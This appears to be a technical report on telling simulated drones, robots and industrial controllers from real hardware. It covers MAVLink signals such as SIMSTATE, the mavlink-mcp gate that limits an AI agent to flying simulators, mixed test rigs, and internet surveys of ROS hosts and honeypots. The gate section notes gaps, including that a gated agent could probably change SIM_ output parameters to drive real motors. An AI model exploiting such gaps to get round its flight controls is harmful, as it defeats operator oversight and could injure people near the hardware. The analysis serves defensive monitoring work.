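ArduPilot's simulated vehicles start at latitude −35.363261 and longitude 149.165230, at an altitude of 584 metres and a heading of 353 degrees. A comment in *SITL.cpp* gives the location as CMAC, a model aircraft field in Canberra. MAVLink usually sends latitude and longitude as whole numbers, multiplied by ten million, so in a raw log these coordinates begin with the digits −3536326 and 1491652.

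If the agent's computer is in Ohio and the drone reports a position at a flying field in Canberra, the drone is almost certainly simulated, unless the agent is controlling it over the internet. People also fly real aircraft at that field, so the position is weaker evidence of a simulator when the developer is in Canberra.

PX4-based boards can also have a default simulated location. In Auterion's *Simulation in Hardware*, a flight computer in on-board simulation appears at Baylands Park, California. Auterion's ground station also warns the user that simulation is on, which is better evidence than the position.

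ArduPilot's users can set the simulated drone's starting position with parameters such as `SIM_OPOS_LAT` and `SIM_OPOS_LNG`, so a position away from the default isn't evidence of a real drone. The instructions suggest this for people who want to start at their own field, and the simulated drone then reports a position where the real one would fly.

### A clock that runs too fast

Simulated time can run faster than real time, which saves hours in testing. ArduPilot has `SIM_SPEEDUP` for this and PX4 has the speed setting mentioned earlier with the launch commands. Many MAVLink messages contain the time in milliseconds since the autopilot started, so a monitor can compare that clock with its own:

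speed = (change in the vehicle's clock) / (change in the monitor's clock)

If the vehicle's clock goes from 120,000 to 420,000 milliseconds while the monitor's clock advances 60 seconds, the vehicle has counted 300 seconds in 60, so its clock is running at five times real time. A working flight controller's clock can't run that fast, since even a poor one is off by far less than one per cent. The source is either a simulator or a recording played back at five times normal speed.

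The comparison needs about a minute of messages, because a radio link that stalls and then delivers everything at once can briefly make the clock seem fast. A speed of 1 is not evidence of real hardware, since simulators often run at normal speed, especially when a person is watching.

### What a monitor has to record

This script asks a vehicle for the two most useful messages without changing any of its settings:

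```python
from pymavlink import mavutil

link = mavutil.mavlink_connection("udpin:127.0.0.1:14550")
hb = link.wait_heartbeat(timeout=10)
if hb is None:
    raise SystemExit("No heartbeat, so no conclusion")
print("autopilot:", hb.autopilot, "simulation flag:", bool(hb.base_mode & 32))

for number, name in [(148, "AUTOPILOT_VERSION"), (164, "SIMSTATE")]:
    link.mav.command_long_send(
        link.target_system, link.target_component,
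        mavutil.mavlink.MAV_CMD_REQUEST_MESSAGE,
        0, number, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
    print(name, link.recv_match(type=name, blocking=True, timeout=5))
```

The printed result isn't a sufficient record by itself. To show that the reply came from the vehicle that later received the take-off order, a monitor also needs:

- the time of each reply on the monitor's own clock
- the link that carried it, and the process at the other end if that is on the same computer
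- the sender's system and component numbers
- the request, and the autopilot's acknowledgement of it
- any later reboot, reconnection or change to a router

The sender's system number matters when two vehicles share a port. If a simulator and a real drone both use number 1, a careless check could pass because of the simulator's SIMSTATE message, and commands sent afterward could also reach the drone.

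An agent's own log often lacks most of what the vehicle reports about itself. *MAVProxy MCP module* describes a set of agent tools that run inside MAVProxy and use its existing link to either a simulator or a real flight controller, so the agent may never handle the address. In mavlink-mcp, each flight reply ends with the height, mode and armed state, which could come from a simulated or a real vehicle. A separate tool, `describe_vehicle`, reports the firmware version, sensor health and other details read from the vehicle. It would be worth calling this tool at the start of every session and saving its output.

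### The gate in mavlink-mcp

As mentioned earlier, mavlink-mcp uses SIMSTATE to decide whether an agent may fly. The check in version 0.1.5 works like this:

1. At start-up, the server looks for the operator's `--enable-actuation` setting. Without it, the agent gets only tools that read, and the server writes nothing to the flight controller.
2. When the agent first calls a tool, the server opens the link and waits for a heartbeat.
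3. If the heartbeat comes from PX4, or from anything other than a multirotor, the server refuses all flight tools.
4. If the vehicle sends SIMSTATE, the server treats it as a simulator and goes to step 6.
5. If there is no SIMSTATE, the server refuses all flight tools unless the operator started it with `--allow-real-vehicle`.
6. The server applies its ordinary flight limits, such as a maximum height, and sends the command.

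The order of steps 3 and 4 makes no difference to the result, because the vehicle has to pass both.

Step 5 also blocks `emergency_stop`, which tells the drone to return to its launch point. This is debatable, because it keeps the agent from sending any flight command to an unidentified aircraft but also keeps it from bringing back a real drone that a person has already flown into trouble.

The program that hosts the language model can also add a check. mavlink-mcp marks its flight tools as destructive, and by default Codex asks the user to confirm before running each one. The instructions suggest turning off these confirmations only for unattended flight, and give a simulator as the example. If they are off, that is a weak sign that the user expected a simulator.

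One line in the options table ties `--allow-real-vehicle` to non-local connections. A gate that worked that way would let through a real drone routed to 127.0.0.1 and would require the switch for a simulator on another machine. According to the safety section, however, the server never relies on the connection string. This is more believable because the instructions for real vehicles repeat the rule, and the table entry is probably left over from an earlier design. Anyone about to rely on the gate should still check whether the line that uses the switch in the installed package tests for SIMSTATE or for a local address.

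The other switch, `--enable-actuation`, does not show that a launch command targets real hardware. *ardupilot-mavlink-mcp*, a separate package with a similar name, is also read-only by default, and its instructions say to add the same switch to arm a simulated vehicle.

### Four targets

The flight tests in mavlink-mcp use only ArduPilot's SITL. The results for the other three targets in this table follow from the documentation and ArduPilot's source code. They hold if the operator has set `--enable-actuation` but not `--allow-real-vehicle`.

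| Target | What the server receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot quadcopter in SITL | ArduPilot heartbeat, SIMSTATE | Flight allowed |
| Real ArduPilot quadcopter, routed to 127.0.0.1 | ArduPilot heartbeat, no SIMSTATE | Flight refused |
| PX4 quadcopter in a simulator | PX4 heartbeat | Flight refused |
| Real board running ArduPilot's simulation firmware | ArduPilot heartbeat, very probably SIMSTATE | Flight very probably allowed |

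With SITL, the gate works as long as SIMSTATE arrives. If the message rate is zero and nothing requests the message, the server will block flights even in the simulator. The operator may then add `--allow-real-vehicle` to keep working. If the switch stays in the settings file or launch command, the gate won't block flight when someone later connects a real drone. The switch is good evidence that the operator allowed real flight, but not that the target was real.

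The gate was designed for controllers routed through a local address, and it handles them well. Normal flight firmware doesn't contain the code that sends SIMSTATE, so the local address doesn't affect the result.

The server would refuse a real PX4 drone just as it refuses a simulated one, so the refusal is safe but doesn't show which is connected. The author plans to add PX4 support, and the gate will then need a different test, because SIMSTATE is one of ArduPilot's own messages. Checking `SYS_HITL` wouldn't be enough, because it may be 0 in a simulator on an ordinary computer.

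The hardest case is a real flight controller running simulation firmware. It very probably sends SIMSTATE, although mavlink-mcp's documentation says that real firmware never does. *SITL.cpp* contains the functions that send SIMSTATE and, under the same build option, settings specific to boards other than an ordinary computer. ArduPilot also describes simulation on a flight controller as behaving almost identically to simulation on a PC.

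The package's claim holds for normal flight firmware, but not for everything that can run on a flight board. SIMSTATE shows that the flight is simulated, but real motors and servos can still move, because ArduPilot's simulation firmware has a setting that passes commands to them. The setting is off by default, so most boards running this firmware are harmless. But an agent that has passed the gate could probably turn it on, because mavlink-mcp blocks agents from changing parameters for fences, failsafes and arming checks, but not those that begin with `SIM_`, as this one does.

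A stricter gate would also read the board number. If a SIMSTATE message comes from a board listed in ArduPilot's catalogue, the server could ask the operator whether anything is connected to the outputs.

### What silence means

If a monitor receives no SIMSTATE message for five seconds, random loss on a poor radio link is unlikely to be the reason. If the vehicle sends four a second and half of all messages are lost, the chance of missing all twenty is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. It is much more likely that nobody requested the message, the whole link is down, or the firmware can't send it.

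The monitor can tell these cases apart by checking the heartbeat and the acknowledgement. If heartbeats keep arriving and an ArduPilot vehicle rejects a direct request for SIMSTATE, the firmware probably has no simulation in it, which is moderate evidence of a real drone. If the heartbeats have stopped as well, the silence doesn't show whether the target is simulated or real. A second program that connects to the TCP port of ArduPilot's simulator also receives nothing, and mavlink-mcp's documentation warns that the vehicle then looks dead when it is only busy.

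These signals exist only after a program has connected, so they can't help someone reviewing the code before it runs. They can also come too late for someone watching it run. The short take-off script sends its arming command almost as soon as it receives a heartbeat, which leaves a person a second or two to notice a real board number and pull the battery. The script, or a server like mavlink-mcp that can hold the command back, therefore has to check the signals before the vehicle arms. It also has to check them again after every reconnection, because the next heartbeat on the same port may come from a different vehicle.

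## Test rigs that mix real and simulated parts

Engineers build test rigs that run a simulated flight on a physical flight controller, so a vehicle's board number can correctly identify real hardware while its SIMSTATE messages correctly report a simulated flight. ArduPilot suggests using such a rig to check that control surfaces move properly throughout a simulated mission, or that a parachute works, without risking an aircraft. Neither "simulator" nor "real hardware" fully describes the rig or shows whether it is safe to stand beside.

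Four facts describe a rig better:

- where the autopilot runs
- where the physics runs
- which sensors are real
- which actuators are enabled

An ordinary SITL quadcopter runs both the autopilot and the physics on a computer, with no real sensors or actuators. Mixed rigs differ in one or more of these respects.

### PX4 HITL: physics on another computer

PX4's HITL mode runs normal firmware on a real board and takes all sensor readings from a simulator on another computer. According to MathWorks' *PX4 Hardware-in-the-Loop System Architecture*, this mode also disables the actuators.

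On such a board `SYS_HITL` is 1. `SYS_AUTOSTART`, which selects the type of vehicle, is 1001 for a quadcopter or 1002 for a plane that takes off vertically. PX4 gives these commands for the simulator, with a line between them that sets environment variables:

```
DONT_RUN=1 make px4_sitl_default gazebo-classic
gazebo Tools/simulation/gazebo-classic/sitl_gazebo-classic/worlds/hitl_iris.world
```

The `make` command only builds the software that Gazebo needs, because it includes `DONT_RUN=1`. Without that setting, `px4_sitl` normally means that the autopilot will run on the computer. The name `hitl_iris.world` is the better clue to where the autopilot runs.

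The serial path is usually in a Gazebo model file, `iris_hitl.sdf`, under `serialDevice`. Gazebo opens the serial port and relays MAVLink messages between the board and QGroundControl over UDP. It can also relay messages for an agent's program, which then contains only a UDP address even though it is commanding a real board. If the board has a wired network connection, Gazebo can reach it over UDP too, so there may be no serial path anywhere.

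Until a restart activates hardware-in-the-loop (HITL) mode, a take-off command could spin the real rotors while the drone in Gazebo stays on the ground. A simple check is to tilt the board by hand before anyone connects a battery. If the horizon on the ground station's display tilts too, the board is using its real motion sensors.

Unmodified PX4 disables actuators during hardware-in-the-loop (HITL) simulation. Some users have edited the start-up scripts to make real motors turn during HITL, with mixed success, so custom firmware should be checked separately.

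### PX4 SIH: physics on the board

SIH runs the physics on the board, so someone who searches the laptop for a running simulator won't find one. The board ignores its real sensors. PX4 lists the simulated sensors as motion sensors, GPS, barometer, compass, airspeed, distance and optical flow (which measures movement over the ground). There is no simulated camera, so any pictures an agent receives from such a rig may well show the real room.

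The usual signs of PX4's simulation-in-hardware (SIH) mode are a `SYS_HITL` value of 2 and a `SYS_AUTOSTART` value from 1100 to 1105. The motor assignments are in parameters beginning `HIL_ACT_FUNC`. PX4's *Simulation-In-Hardware (SIH)* explains that SIH uses these instead of the normal `PWM_MAIN_FUNC` parameters to avoid using the real outputs.

Parameters beginning `SIH_` are much weaker evidence of simulation than ArduPilot's `SIM_` parameters. They show that the firmware includes the simulation module, but not that the simulation is running. The default firmware for many boards includes this module.

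A viewer can make the location of the physics unclear. This command opens a serial port at a high speed and starts jMAVSim, a simple drone simulator:

```
./Tools/simulation/jmavsim/jmavsim_run.sh -q -d /dev/ttyACM0 -b 2000000 -o
```

The `-o` flag turns off jMAVSim's physics, so jMAVSim only draws the aircraft that the board is simulating. Without `-o`, the physics may be running on the computer, since *HITL Simulation*, from an older PX4 manual, lists jMAVSim as a simulator for HITL.

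To let an actuator move during SIH, someone has to take two steps. PX4 gives the example of testing a winch or gripper:

1. Assign a function to a real output. `param set-default PWM_MAIN_FUNC3 407` makes output 3 follow a control on the handheld transmitter.
2. Type `pwm_out start` in the MAVLink shell, a text console on the board. `pwm_out stop` turns the outputs off again.

After someone has run `pwm_out start`, a monitor shouldn't treat the simulation flag in the heartbeat as a sign that nothing can move. PX4 warns users to remove the propellers before controlling throttle actuators this way.

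SIH can also run without a board. The command `make px4_sitl sihsim_quadx` runs the same physics model on an ordinary computer, where `PWM_MAIN_FUNC` parameters control the simulated motors. A reader therefore has to know where the autopilot runs before treating these parameters as a sign of real outputs.

Simulations on ModalAI's VOXL 2, which runs PX4 and Linux on one board, don't leave the usual traces. ModalAI's *PX4 Simulation in Hardware (SIH)* starts the simulation with `voxl-px4 -S`, while a lower-case `-s` starts HITL. The start-up doesn't rely on `SYS_HITL=2`, and `SYS_AUTOSTART` is 4001, the number for an ordinary quadcopter, so a monitor that checks only those two parameters would miss the simulation. Better clues are the `-S` flag, the file `/data/px4/param/sih_parameters` and the identifiers of PX4's simulated sensors. `CBRK_SUPPLY_CHK` is also set to 894281, which skips the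 battery check because the simulation needs no battery.

### ArduPilot's Simulation on Hardware

ArduPilot's version of on-board simulation needs special firmware, which ArduPilot offers ready-made only for quadcopters with a Cube Orange flight controller. For other boards and vehicles, developers build the firmware with `sitl-on-hw.py` or add `env SIM_ENABLED 1` to the board's definition file. The board's start-up messages may then include a name ending in `SimOnHardWare`.

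The motion sensors, GPS and compass have to be simulated because the board stays still while the simulated aircraft flies. The script configures this, including setting `SIM_MAG1_DEVID` to 97539 for the compass. It also disables the safety switch, a button that otherwise keeps the motors off until someone presses it. Arming still requires transmitter input, but a program can imitate that over MAVLink.

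Before a simulation, ArduPilot gives this procedure for wiping the parameters that the real and simulated aircraft share:

1. Save the parameters, missions, fences and rally points (alternative places to return to) to files.
2. Set `FORMAT_VERSION` to 0.
3. Restart the board, which resets the parameters to their defaults.

A log entry that sets `FORMAT_VERSION` to 0 suggests that someone is changing a board's role, but it doesn't show whether the board is moving into or out of simulation. The next firmware upload or parameter file should show which.

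The physics can also run on a separate computer. ArduPilot provides a script that puts the firmware on a CubeRed board with the address 172.16.3.100 and takes the physics from a computer at 172.16.3.160. This lets engineers use a more detailed model, such as one built in the modelling program Simulink. The board doesn't seem to start without the outside physics program, so a board that looks broken may only be missing its simulator.

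### Working out the output masks

Two parameters determine which real outputs a simulated ArduPilot flight can operate. `SIM_OH_MASK` controls the servo and motor channels, and `SIM_OH_RELAY_MSK` controls the relays. Each is a bit mask, a number that stores a row of on-off choices. Channel 1 is worth 1, channel 2 is worth 2, channel 3 is worth 4, and the value keeps doubling:

value of channel *n* = 2^(*n* − 1)

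To enable the first four channels, add 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 to get 15. A relay mask of 3 is 1 + 2, which enables the first two relays. This line of Python converts a mask back into channel numbers:

```python
mask = 11
print([n + 1 for n in range(32) if mask >> n & 1])    # prints [1, 2, 4]
```

The function of those channels depends on the aircraft. On a quadcopter, the first four usually drive the four motors, so a mask of 15 lets all of them turn. On a plane with ArduPilot's usual channel order, channel 3 is the throttle and the other three move control surfaces. A mask of 11 would let someone test the surfaces with the engine off, while a mask of 15 would also let the engine run.

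*SITL.cpp* sets `SIM_OH_MASK` to 0 by default, so no channel works until someone changes it. The relay mask also defaults to 0 on a flight board. On an ordinary computer it allows every relay by default, which is harmless because the computer has none. A non-zero relay mask in a saved file therefore matters only if the firmware is running on a board.

ArduPilot warns users to remove or disable all propellers and other dangerous actuators before changing these masks. It also tells them to be ready to cut the power if a control surface strains against its limit, and to keep clear of places where moving parts could trap them.

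### SITL with real devices attached

The reverse mixture keeps the autopilot and the physics on a laptop and attaches a real device. ArduPilot gives this command for developers who need to test the software for a GPS receiver:

```
sim_vehicle.py -A "--serial2=uart:/dev/ttyUSB0" --console --map
```

The flight is still simulated and a GPS receiver has no moving parts, so the setup is harmless even though its launch command contains a real serial path.

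ArduPilot describes the `--serial2` option as replacing the simulated GPS, but its current list of ports puts the GPS on serial 3, and serial 2 is normally a telemetry port. Anyone reading such a command should therefore check which port it replaces and what device is connected.

A real GPS receiver also weakens one of the earlier clues, because it reports the position of the desk instead of the simulator's default location in Canberra. If SIMSTATE messages place the aircraft in Canberra while the GPS readings place it in the office, the setup is probably this kind of rig.

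Some attached devices move. ArduPilot describes sending a simulated aircraft's MAVLink messages through a real radio to AntennaTracker, its software for a motorised antenna that follows an aircraft. The real antenna can then turn to follow the simulated aircraft. ArduPilot's *Adding Simulated Peripherals to sim_vehicle* also has an entry for a real serial gimbal, the motorised mount that points a camera. These movements are usually small, but a large antenna can still hit someone.

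A test rig may also connect its real and simulated parts through CAN, a cable that carries messages between a drone's devices, including some motor controllers. Setting `SIM_CAN_TYPE1` to 1 makes ArduPilot's simulator use SocketCAN, the Linux interface for CAN. According to the documentation of DroneCAN, a protocol for these devices, a SocketCAN interface can be virtual, such as `vcan0`, or belong to a USB adapter, so the setting alone doesn't show whether any real device is connected.

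A similar-looking option, `--serial5=logic_async_csv:` followed by a file name, needs no device because it replays data recorded from real equipment. ArduPilot's example file is named after a Hobbywing motor controller, but the simulation runs without one.

### Simulated sensors on a board in normal flight mode

PX4's HITL and ArduPilot's Simulation on Hardware both put the autopilot into a simulation mode. An engineer can instead leave the autopilot in its normal mode and replace the sensors connected to it. For example, a program can imitate an external navigation unit and send simulated readings to the board's serial port. The autopilot processes these readings as it would real ones, so they don't cause it to block the motors.

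A mixed rig can use two USB-to-serial adapters, with the transmit wire of each connected to the receive wire of the other. The simulator writes to one adapter and the robot's computer reads from the other. Both adapters have real device paths such as `/dev/ttyUSB0`, and the robot's settings look the same as on a real vehicle. The radio and servo controllers on the rig may also be real.

*Ardupilot Cyphal HITL simulation configuration* describes a rig that sends simulated sensor readings to a real flight controller over CAN, using a protocol called Cyphal. The user builds modified ArduPilot firmware with the same kind of commands as for a real flight:

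```
./waf configure --board CUAVv5
./waf --targets bin/arducopter --upload
```

The user then disables the board's own sensors and calibrates the simulated ones. Turning the real board should then no longer change its estimated orientation. Setting `CAN_D1_PROTOCOL` to 13 and `GPS_TYPE` to 24 configures the board to use Cyphal devices, but a real aircraft with Cyphal sensors could have the same values. The firmware does display one warning about the Cyphal motion sensor to remind the user that this is a simulation. If no data arrives over CAN, the vehicle reports that it isn't ready to fly.

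None of the configuration steps turns off the board's motor outputs, and one disables the safety switch. If motors and a battery are connected, it is safest to assume that a simulated take-off will spin the motors.

These rigs are the hardest to recognise over MAVLink. With normal firmware, there is no SIMSTATE message or `SIM_` parameter, and the autopilot would not normally set the simulation flag. A gate that requires SIMSTATE would block an agent from flying, which is the safe result. To identify the rig, someone has to tilt the board or trace the sensor cable to its source.

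### What each rig names, what answers and what can move

This table applies the three questions from the start to each rig. It assumes unmodified firmware except where a row says otherwise.

| Rig | What the code names | What answers | Can anything move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX4 HITL | Usually a local UDP address; the serial path is in the simulator's files | A real board flying a simulated aircraft | No, once the mode is active |
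| PX4 SIH on a board | A serial path, or a local address through a router | A real board flying a simulated aircraft | Only after someone assigns a real output and runs `pwm_out start` |
| PX4 SIH on a computer | A local UDP address | PX4 on the computer | No |
| ArduPilot Simulation on Hardware, both masks 0 | A serial path, or a local address through a router | A real board with simulation firmware | No |
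| The same board with `SIM_OH_MASK` at 15 | The same path or address | The same board | Yes, whatever is on channels 1 to 4 |
| SITL with a real GPS receiver | A local address; the serial path is in the launch command | ArduPilot on the computer | No |
| SITL with a real gimbal or antenna tracker | A local address; the serial path is in the launch command | ArduPilot on the computer | Yes, the gimbal or antenna |
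| Simulated sensors on a board in normal flight mode | A serial path, or a local address through a router | A real board that appears to be on a real aircraft | Yes, anything with wiring and power |

"Yes" means the software allows movement. A flight controller powered only by USB usually can't turn a drone's motors, because the motors run on the battery.

Suppose an agent's program opens `/dev/ttyACM0` and orders a climb to ten metres. The board is running SIH, and nobody has started its real outputs. The device path and the board are both real, but nothing on the bench moves.

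A program can spin real motors even when its connection looks simulated. Suppose an agent's program orders a drone to climb through 127.0.0.1:14550, and MAVProxy forwards the order to a Cube Orange flight controller running Simulation on Hardware. The controller sends back SIMSTATE messages and a simulated position in Canberra. If a battery is connected and `SIM_OH_MASK` is 15, which passes outputs 1 to 4 through to the hardware, the order also spins four real motors on the bench.

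A reviewer who relied on the address would probably misjudge both sessions. Checking for a simulated flight would classify the SIH board correctly but not the Cube Orange, which counts as live hardware. A monitor should therefore read the output settings before the vehicle arms and raise an alert if anyone later changes `SIM_OH_MASK` or `SIM_OH_RELAY_MSK`, or runs `pwm_out start`. Those alerts would come when the software first allows movement, but someone at the bench would still have to check whether the propellers are off.

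## Internet surveys that sorted simulated systems from physical ones

Researchers who scan the internet for robots and industrial controllers can't see the machines they find, so they have to judge from the responses whether each one is simulated or physical. Their rules are close to those a monitor might apply to an agent's target, and we can see where the rules go wrong because the researchers published their counts.

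### Three surveys of ROS robots

*Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) reports the first survey of this kind for robots. The researchers looked for systems running ROS 1, in which a central program called the master keeps a list of every topic and normally listens on TCP port 11311. By default, the master responds to anyone who can reach it. Between December 2017 and January 2018, the researchers scanned about 3.7 billion public addresses three times. When a master responded, they requested the names of its topics, services and parameters. They read sensor data or sent movement commands only in later tests with the owners' consent.

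A host counted as a simulation if its topic names pointed to a simulator such as Gazebo, or if it had a parameter called `use_sim_time` or `fake`. It counted as a robot only if it showed signs of both a sensor and an actuator and no signs of a simulator. Many hosts fit neither category, including some that had only sensors and others that were "empty", with a master running but nothing connected to it.

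In *aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots*, Mayoral Vilches, Olalde Mendia and colleagues (2018) scanned the same port twice and sorted the results by hand into empty, real and simulated. Their tool can also read the certificates of SROS, a secured version of ROS. The certificates in SROS's demonstration set-up misspell "State" as "Sate", so a host with that misspelling probably belongs to someone who is still testing.

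Chen and colleagues made three scans, about a month apart, between September and November 2023. They labelled a host a simulation if it had Gazebo names, a service for playing back recorded data, or `use_sim_time` set to true. They labelled every other host "Likely-Physical".

| Survey | Hosts in each scan | Simulated | Real or likely physical | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMarinis and colleagues | 144, 122, 102 | 37, 32, 21 | 19, 13, 12 | 88, 77, 69 |
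| Mayoral Vilches and colleagues | 56, 106 | 3, 17 | 11, 36 | 42, 53 |
| Chen and colleagues | 202, 196, 185 | 33, 28, 31 | 169, 168, 154 | No such category |

Across all its scans, the first survey labelled 12 per cent of hosts as robots, while the last labelled 84 per cent as likely physical. Most of that gap comes from their different definitions. If DeMarinis and colleagues had counted every host without a simulator marker as physical, their figure would have been about 76 per cent.

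The simulated share fell from 24 per cent in the first survey to 16 per cent in the last, mainly, it seems, because of robot vacuum cleaners. Chen and colleagues found an average of 57 of them per scan, while the first survey found none. Without them, the simulated share in 2023 would have been 22 per cent.

### What "likely physical" includes

Chen and colleagues classified a host as physical hardware when they found no evidence of a simulator. They had no independent record of which hosts were real, so they couldn't measure how often this rule was wrong.

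The size of the error depends on what share of simulations show one of the markers. The scans found an average of 31 marked simulations and 163 likely physical hosts, and the data are consistent with a share of either 80 or 50 per cent. At 80 per cent, there were about 39 simulations per scan on average, and 8 of them were among the 163. At 50 per cent, there were 62, and 31 of them were among the 163, so almost one in five of the likely physical hosts was a simulation.

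The "likely physical" category also includes hosts with no robot at all, real or simulated. In the same study, Chen and colleagues set up 38 honeypots on cloud servers, each running a ROS tutorial in which one program sends a short text to another every second. They removed these servers from their results, but under their rule each one would have counted as likely physical because it ran no simulator. The published counts still include 20 sightings of other people's tutorials in that category. Another 246 of the 491 likely physical sightings, about half, have no identified robot type.

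The three scans produced 27 drone sightings. Of these, 24 were likely physical drones, and the three simulated ones all came from the first scan. The same drone may have been counted three times, because 61 hosts of all types appeared in all three scans.

Chen and colleagues recognised drones by names such as `quadrotor` and `mavros`. But MAVROS, the MAVLink translator, also works with simulated autopilots. If PX4 runs with a simulator outside ROS and the ROS programs use ordinary time, all three simulator markers may be absent. The 24 drone sightings had no simulator marker, but some may still have been of simulated drones.

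The evidence that the cleaning robots are physical is stronger, because their hostnames and topics, such as `clean_mode`, match the software of mass-produced vacuum cleaners, including those made by ILIFE. Few people have a reason to simulate a particular vacuum cleaner and leave the simulation on the internet.

One clear improvement in the 2023 rule, from Chen and colleagues, is that it checks the value of `use_sim_time`. DeMarinis and colleagues had retrieved the names of most parameters but not their values, so their rule counted a real robot with `use_sim_time` set to false as a simulation. In Chen and colleagues' three scans, the parameter was present in 99 sightings, and 28 of those were likely physical because it was false and there was no other marker of simulation. If those 28 were physical, the earlier rule would have misclassified them all as simulations. A monitor that searches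 an agent's files for `use_sim_time` without checking its value would make the same mistake.

DeMarinis and colleagues knew the identity of a few hosts in the first survey. Two were their own robots, a Baxter (a two-armed research robot) and a drone, which they hadn't meant to expose. Another was Herb2, a robot at the University of Washington. With its operators' permission, they viewed its camera images and moved its neck over the internet. These cases show that the scans reached real machines, but three robots are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole list.

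A correct label can go out of date. DeMarinis and colleagues matched 89 hosts across two or more scans, and 25 changed category. One computer had simulator topics on two university networks, then appeared on a nearby home internet connection with no topics. An agent's target could also change within an afternoon if a colleague closes the simulator and starts the robot's driver.

All three surveys searched for ROS 1 masters. ROS 2 has no master, and Chen and colleagues left scanning for ROS 2 to future work, so the surveys' figures don't cover these newer systems, which an agent is more likely to use.

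### A census of industrial controllers

For industrial equipment, the usual question is whether a host is a controller or a honeypot. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) tried to distinguish the two for 17 protocols, including Modbus, in *All that Glitters is not Gold*. They used data from Censys, a company that scans every port on public addresses, and counted only hosts that completed an exchange in one of the protocols. A search by port number alone returned about 23 times as many hosts, and the extra ones were other services or decoys that don't use an industrial protocol. This suggests that port 502, the standard Modbus port, is weak evidence of what an agent's code targets.

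They then sorted the hosts by how confident they were that each was a honeypot:

| Label | What a host needs for this label |
|---|---|
| High-confidence honeypot | A reply that matches known honeypot software, such as the plant name "Mouser Factory", a default in the honeypot program Conpot |
| Medium-confidence honeypot | An address at a hosting company, more than 30 open ports, or both of the weaker signs below |
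| Low-confidence honeypot | One weaker sign: a university address, or 11 to 30 open ports |
| Potentially real | None of these |

The reasoning behind the middle rows is that a factory's PLC is unlikely to be in a rented data centre and usually offers only a few services. T-Pot, a package that combines many honeypots, had 64,527 open ports when the researchers set it up.

The April 2024 survey found 139,876 hosts, and 20,342 of them (15 per cent) were suspected honeypots. Confidence was high for only 1,713 of these, medium for 11,878 and low for 6,751. By January 2025, the total had risen to 156,630 hosts and the suspected share to 25 per cent. Excluding the low-confidence group, the share rose from 10 to 21 per cent.

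Almost all of the rise came from one protocol, WDBRPC, which engineers use to debug devices that run the VxWorks operating system. Suspected WDBRPC honeypots increased by 19,880, slightly more than the increase for all protocols together. The share of suspected honeypots among Modbus systems rose only from about 8 to 10 per cent, so the overall figure of 25 per cent would badly mislead someone checking an unfamiliar Modbus address.

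The measured share of honeypots also depends on how thoroughly researchers look for them. Mladenov and colleagues list earlier surveys that put the share between 0.1 and 8 per cent. Some of those surveys looked for only one kind of honeypot or relied on another company's score.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, they were able to check some of their labels:

- They ran two honeypots themselves, and their method put both in the high-confidence group.
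- A Dutch research network confirmed that cybersecurity researchers had set up four suspected honeypots.
- A large energy company confirmed that a host they had labelled real was a real device, exposed by accident.
- They sent a deliberately incorrect greeting to Siemens controllers, which real ones should reject. This exposed 183 honeypots, and the main method had already caught 157 of them, or 86 per cent.

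The last check is the most useful because it gives a rate. But it covers only one protocol and one type of flaw in honeypot software, so the rate for better-made honeypots is probably lower. The researchers give the example of a honeypot on a company's network, with one open port and no known default values, which would count as real.

The census is good evidence about decoys, but its two main groups don't correspond to simulated and physical equipment. A developer's pymodbus test server on a home internet connection, with no other open ports, would count as "potentially real". A plant simulator on a rented server would count as a medium-confidence honeypot, even though nobody built it to deceive anyone.

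### Packet lifetimes and TCP windows

Software can copy a PLC's Modbus replies correctly but send them in packets that still show traces of the computer it runs on. One trace is the time-to-live (TTL), a counter in every internet packet. The sender's operating system sets its starting value, and each router along the way subtracts one. Linux normally starts at 64 and Windows at 128. *Time-to-Lie* (Williams, Edwards and Gardiner, 2024) reports measured starting values of 30 for the Siemens S7-1200 range, 60 for the S7-300 and 255 for the S7-1500.

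The researchers estimated a device's starting TTL by adding the TTL left in its reply to the number of routers on the route, then choosing the nearest known starting value. For example, a reply that arrives with a TTL of 46 after passing 14 routers gives a sum of 60, which fits an S7-300. But a reply can take a different route from the one the researchers measured. If their router count is three too high, the sum is 63, and the same controller looks like a Linux computer.

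Williams and colleagues searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for Siemens part numbers and known honeypot text, and got usable results for 5,141 hosts. The TTL method agreed with Shodan's own honeypot score for 3,176 hosts and disagreed for 1,958. Neither method is a reliable reference, so their agreement doesn't measure accuracy.

The disagreements show more about the method's limits. In 431 cases, the TTL suggested a real controller but Shodan reported a honeypot, and closer inspection tended to support Shodan. In another 1,526, the TTL suggested a honeypot but Shodan reported a real device. Sixty-four of those contained well-known honeypot text, so the TTL method had found honeypots that Shodan missed. But more than 800 were models whose normal TTL the researchers hadn't measured, and some of those may be real controllers whose TTL starts at 64.

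Cordeiro and Vasilomanolakis, whose scan of non-standard Modbus ports came up earlier, also used the TCP window. This is the amount of data a computer is ready to accept before the sender has to wait. Newer systems advertise a small number and a scaling exponent *S*, from 0 to 14:

actual window = advertised window × 2^*S*

Many older controllers don't support scaling, so their window can't exceed 65,535 bytes. Cordeiro and Vasilomanolakis measured Conpot and four Python Modbus programs, including pymodbus, on a local Linux network, and then Conpot on cloud servers:

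| Set-up | TTL on arrival | Advertised window | Multiplier (2^*S*) | Actual window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conpot and Python Modbus programs, local | 64 | 6,370 to 6,379 | 64 | About 408,000 bytes |
| Conpot in the cloud | 40 to 47 | 502 to 509 | 128 to 256 | 64,240 to 65,152 bytes |

Cordeiro and Vasilomanolakis attribute the cloud values to how cloud providers manage their networks. The TTLs also have a simpler explanation, since a Linux packet that starts at 64 would arrive with 40 to 47 after passing through 17 to 24 routers. The cloud windows are all below 65,535 bytes, so their size alone wouldn't distinguish Conpot from an old controller, though the use of window scaling might.

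The researchers used these values as filters and picked out 6,591 potential honeypots from about 6 million addresses that responded on the Modbus and Siemens ports they scanned. They describe the clues as "not definitive on their own" and the work as preliminary. They had no list of confirmed honeypots to check the 6,591 against.

A more basic problem with using these fingerprints on an agent's target is that the operating system normally sets the TTL and the TCP window, which is probably why the local Python programs all gave the same values. The fingerprint is evidence of a Linux computer, so OpenPLC on a Raspberry Pi that switches a real pump could easily look the same as a pymodbus test server.

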